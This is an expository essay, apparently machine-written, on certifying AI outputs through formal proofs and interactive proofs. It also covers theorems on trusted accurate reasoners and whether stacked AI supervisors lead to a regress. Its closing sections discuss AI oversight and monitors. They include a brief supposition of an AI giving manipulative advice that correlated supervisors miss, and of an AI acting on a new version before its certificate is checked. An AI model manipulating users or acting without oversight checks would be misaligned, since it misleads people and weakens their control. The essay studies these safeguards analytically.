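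A machine can prove that it has a trait even if no procedure can decide, for every machine, whether it has that trait. For example, no procedure can decide for every program whether it will ever output a forbidden word, but a program that filters the word from all its output can come with a short proof that it never will. The program could write the proof itself if it has access to its own code. Software engineers call a program that comes with a proof of its safety *proof-carrying code*. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this, because the proof is about the program's outputs and doesn't assume that all the program's conclusions are true.

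Recent mathematics shows how much this can achieve. No procedure can decide which sentences of arithmetic are true, but AI systems have proved some very hard ones. In December 2026, the AI company Google DeepMind posted two papers in number theory. The first is about *class groups*, which measure how badly unique factorisation into primes fails in certain extensions of the whole numbers. It proves that a particular part of these groups has an average size of exactly 2 in one family of number systems, as mathematicians had predicted in the 1980s. According to Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026), a team of AI agents developed the proofs under the guidance of the mathematician Carlo Pagano, and Lean checked the main theorems without any extra axioms. Nobody has to decide whether the agents are good judges of their own work. (A certificate only helps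 people who have it, though. DeepMind posted the papers before the Lean files, so at first readers could study the written proofs but not rerun the check.)

The certificate can be much longer than the claim. In Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, a team of Claude agents took about eleven days to produce a proof with 29,511 theorems and roughly 13 million lines of code. People wrote no mathematics except the one-line statement of the theorem. To rely on the result, a reader has to understand that line and trust the checker, but does not have to read the proof.

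### What a certificate leaves unproved

A Lean file can assume extra axioms, or contain the placeholder "sorry" where a proof is missing. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out that a single command lists the axioms behind a theorem. Checking that the formal statement matches the intended claim is harder. Lean only guarantees that the proof establishes the statement in the file, so a person has to read the statement and make the comparison.

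It is easy to misstate the trait that a proof is supposed to establish. Suppose a sorting program comes with a proof that its output is always in increasing order. A program that always outputs an empty list has this trait too, because the statement doesn't require the output to contain the same items as the input. Fermat's last theorem is hard to misstate because it is about whole numbers and fits on one line. Nobody has a comparable statement of "harmless" or "moral". A machine could be proved to satisfy some definition of harmlessness and still do harm that the definition left out.

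The checker might also have a bug. After an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November 2026, the Lean community certified the statement and the proof separately. According to its announcement, quoted in Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026), the community ran the proof through Lean's official kernel, which does the checking, and through several independent checkers in different programming languages. A false proof would have had to be accepted by all of them. Two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof. These formal proofs assume set theory, and anyone who doubts it would also have to doubt most of mathematics.

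Finally, the hardware might fail. Rerunning the check on a different kind of computer makes it very unlikely that the same fault will occur twice. A proof about a program doesn't cover a computer that runs an altered copy of it or has faulty memory. These are ordinary engineering problems, and people can reduce them without trusting the certified machine's reports.

### Models trained to prove their answers

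A certificate can be an *interactive proof* instead of a written one. In an interactive proof, a verifier questions a prover and may choose its questions at random. Suppose a colour-blind man has two balls that look the same to him, and a friend tells him that one is red and the other green. He puts the balls behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, and asks the friend whether he did. If the colours differ, the friend always gets it right. If they don't, the friend can only guess, and has less than a one in a million chance of guessing right 20 times in a row. So 20 right answers in a row can convince the man that the colours differ, even though he can't see the difference.

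Amit and colleagues train models to take the part of the friend. People write the verifier by hand and prove that it meets two conditions:

- *Completeness.* Some honest prover can convince the verifier of the correct answer to every question.
- *Soundness.* For every question and every wrong answer, no prover has more than a small probability s of convincing the verifier.

Soundness holds even against provers with unlimited computing power and access to the verifier's code. A model is *β-Self-Proving* if, on questions drawn from a given distribution, it convinces the verifier with probability at least β. Its answers are then correct with probability at least β − s.

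The model's success rate is only an average over questions, but the protection against wrong answers applies to every question. If the model can't handle Bob's question, he will almost certainly get no certificate, and can try again or find a better model.

Amit and colleagues tested this on greatest common divisors, using a small transformer and numbers up to 10,000. The certificate is a pair of whole numbers. For 60 and 42, the answer is 6 and the certificate could be −2 and 3, because −2 × 60 + 3 × 42 = 6. A verifier only has to check this sum and confirm that 6 divides both 60 and 42. Any number that divides both must also divide the sum, so none can be larger than 6. Here s is zero, because no certificate works for a wrong answer.

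| Training | Correct answers | Correct answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Answers with certificates | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then rewards for convincing the verifier | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Answers with certificates and intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

The model in the second row gave the right answer but could not prove it on more than a third of the questions, so a missing certificate is weak evidence that an answer is wrong. The intermediate steps came from Euclid's algorithm, a standard method for calculating the greatest common divisor. Models trained on these steps could also prove answers that needed more steps than the training examples contained.

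This demonstration uses an easy problem, since Bob could calculate the divisor himself. Each kind of question also needs its own verifier and, with current training methods, its own model. But interactive proofs can in principle handle every yes/no problem that a program can solve with polynomial memory, including whether a given ReLU network ever produces a forbidden output for inputs within certain limits. A powerful enough prover could therefore convince a fast verifier that a network never produces one, even if no short written proof exists.

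However, the prover might need an impractical amount of time. A narrower range of problems has *doubly efficient* protocols, in which the prover is reasonably fast too, and *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) proposes these protocols as a route to AI safety.

### Accuracy without trust

Certificates make it unnecessary to trust the machine. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, ask what happens when people do trust it. They consider systems that may answer a question or abstain, and define three properties:

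- A system is *accurate* if it never gives a false answer.
- A group of people *trusts* a system if everyone in the group assumes that it is accurate.
- A system has *human-level reasoning* if, for every question to which some human has a provably correct answer, it has at least some chance of answering correctly.

A system's accuracy is separate from its users' trust in it. A system may be accurate although nobody has established this, and people may trust an inaccurate system because their tests missed its mistakes. Panigrahy and Sharan prove that an accurate system that somebody trusts cannot have human-level reasoning.

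Their main example is a system A that reads programs and tries to determine whether they halt on every input. A *trace* is a complete record of one of A's runs, step by step. The proof uses a program G, which takes a program P and a text T and works roughly like this:

- Check whether T is a genuine trace in which A examines P and concludes that P always halts. If it isn't, halt.
- If it is, run P on the input (P, T).

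Checking a trace is like checking a proof, so the first step always finishes. G reaches the second step only if A has concluded that P always halts. If A is accurate, P does always halt, so the second step finishes too. Therefore, if A is accurate, G always halts.

But A can't reach this conclusion. Suppose it did, and let T be the trace. Given the input (G, T), G would find that the trace is genuine and run G on (G, T), which would do the same thing again, and so on forever. G would not always halt after all, so A would have made a mistake. (In the original version, G also changes the output of P, which gives a contradiction more directly.)

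An accurate A must therefore abstain on G, while anyone who trusts A can prove in a few lines that G always halts. Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to other traits, including whether a program is harmful. If a trusted, accurate checker for harmful programs always halts and does no harm itself, it fails on some question about harm that a person can settle. They also prove a version for systems that make mistakes but are calibrated to within 25 percentage points.

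In a version with deadlines, trusting A saves time. For any number of steps N, there is a program that doesn't halt within N steps, and someone who trusts A can prove this in a few lines. A can find this out too, but only by running for almost N steps, and N could be a trillion.

### Whether people face the same limit

The person's advantage comes from the premise that A is accurate. A can also prove that *if* A is accurate, then G always halts. But A can't use its own accuracy as a premise to conclude that G always halts, because giving that answer would make the premise false. Lucas overlooked this gap. Panigrahy and Sharan avoid his conclusion, writing that they aren't arguing for the strict superiority of human reasoning.

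People face a similar limit. Suppose a program prompts Anna to type whether it will halt, and waits an hour for her reply. If she types "yes", it goes into an endless loop, and otherwise it halts. If Anna never types anything false, she won't type "yes", so the program will halt. Her friend Ben trusts her and can predict this. Anna can predict it too, and can even tell Ben, but she can't type the correct answer.

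The program restricts Anna less than G restricts A, because it depends only on what she types, while G responds to any genuine record of A reaching the conclusion. If a computer could in principle simulate Anna, someone could write a version of G for her. If she is accurate, she could then never conclude that it always halts, although Ben could. By Panigrahy and Sharan's definition, Anna would lack human-level reasoning, and so would every other accurate person whom somebody else trusts. The theorem is therefore better evidence of a difference between oneself and others than between machines and people. Alexander's ordered families of machines have the same feature, since each machine can settle questions about the machines below it that those machines can't settle themselves.

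The limit also makes little difference to a machine's users. A could attach a certificate to the statement "if I am accurate, G always halts", which is true whether or not A is accurate. A user who trusts A can then conclude that G always halts. Panigrahy and Sharan's systems can't give this answer because they have only three possible replies, but a language model could.

Panigrahy and Sharan allow trust in a system to rest on theoretical proofs, on testing or on both. If the user trusts A because it has given a million correct answers, then the user's belief that G always halts also depends on those answers, however rigorous the rest of the argument is. If A has a rare fault that the tests missed, G might run forever.

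### Supervisors without end

When people can't check a powerful AI themselves, they might have another AI supervise it. Gumbau Mezquita argues that the supervisor would then need checking too. If it observes only a limited set of situations, it will miss whatever happens outside them. To avoid this, it must be able to represent everything the first AI might do, so it has to be *Turing-complete*, meaning that it can run any program. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that it must be a general AI itself and therefore needs its own supervisor, so however many supervisors are added, the last one remains uncertified.

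The point about limited observation is correct for a supervisor who can only watch behaviour. A proof checker instead reads a proof, which can cover infinitely many inputs. Interactive proofs are an even clearer counterexample, since they let a weak verifier check claims by a prover with unlimited computing power.

Being Turing-complete also doesn't make a system a general AI. Conway's Game of Life is Turing-complete, and it doesn't need a supervisor. A proof checker doesn't have to be Turing-complete, because it never has to run a program that might not halt.

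The theorem behind the regress also assumes that every supervisor rewrites itself in ways that could make it unsafe. Gumbau Mezquita gives a reason for supervisors to be powerful, but not for them to keep rewriting themselves. For example, people can examine a proof checker once and then leave it unchanged.

Gumbau Mezquita discusses proof-carrying code elsewhere in the paper and accepts that its verifier stays fast, but objects that the AI will be unable to carry out safe actions whose proofs are too complex. The AI will also have to wait for each check, since running a new version of itself before the check has finished means acting without a certificate. Both are real drawbacks, and they may be serious for an AI that has to react quickly, but neither leads to a regress.

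Somebody still has to check the proof checker, but each step can lead to something simpler, rather than to a more powerful AI that is harder to understand. The 13 million lines about Fermat's last theorem depend on a far smaller checker, and other people can write a second checker to compare it with. The process ends with a few programs that many people have examined and some axioms that mathematicians already accept. Like ordinary mathematics, this doesn't provide absolute certainty.

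The regress is a more serious problem for traits that nobody can define formally. No simple program can check whether an AI's advice is manipulative, so people may need a capable AI to judge it, and they can assess that AI's judgement only by its track record. A second supervisor can help if it makes different mistakes. If each supervisor misses 10% of manipulative answers and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 1%, but if they learned from the same data and miss the same answers, both will still miss 10%.
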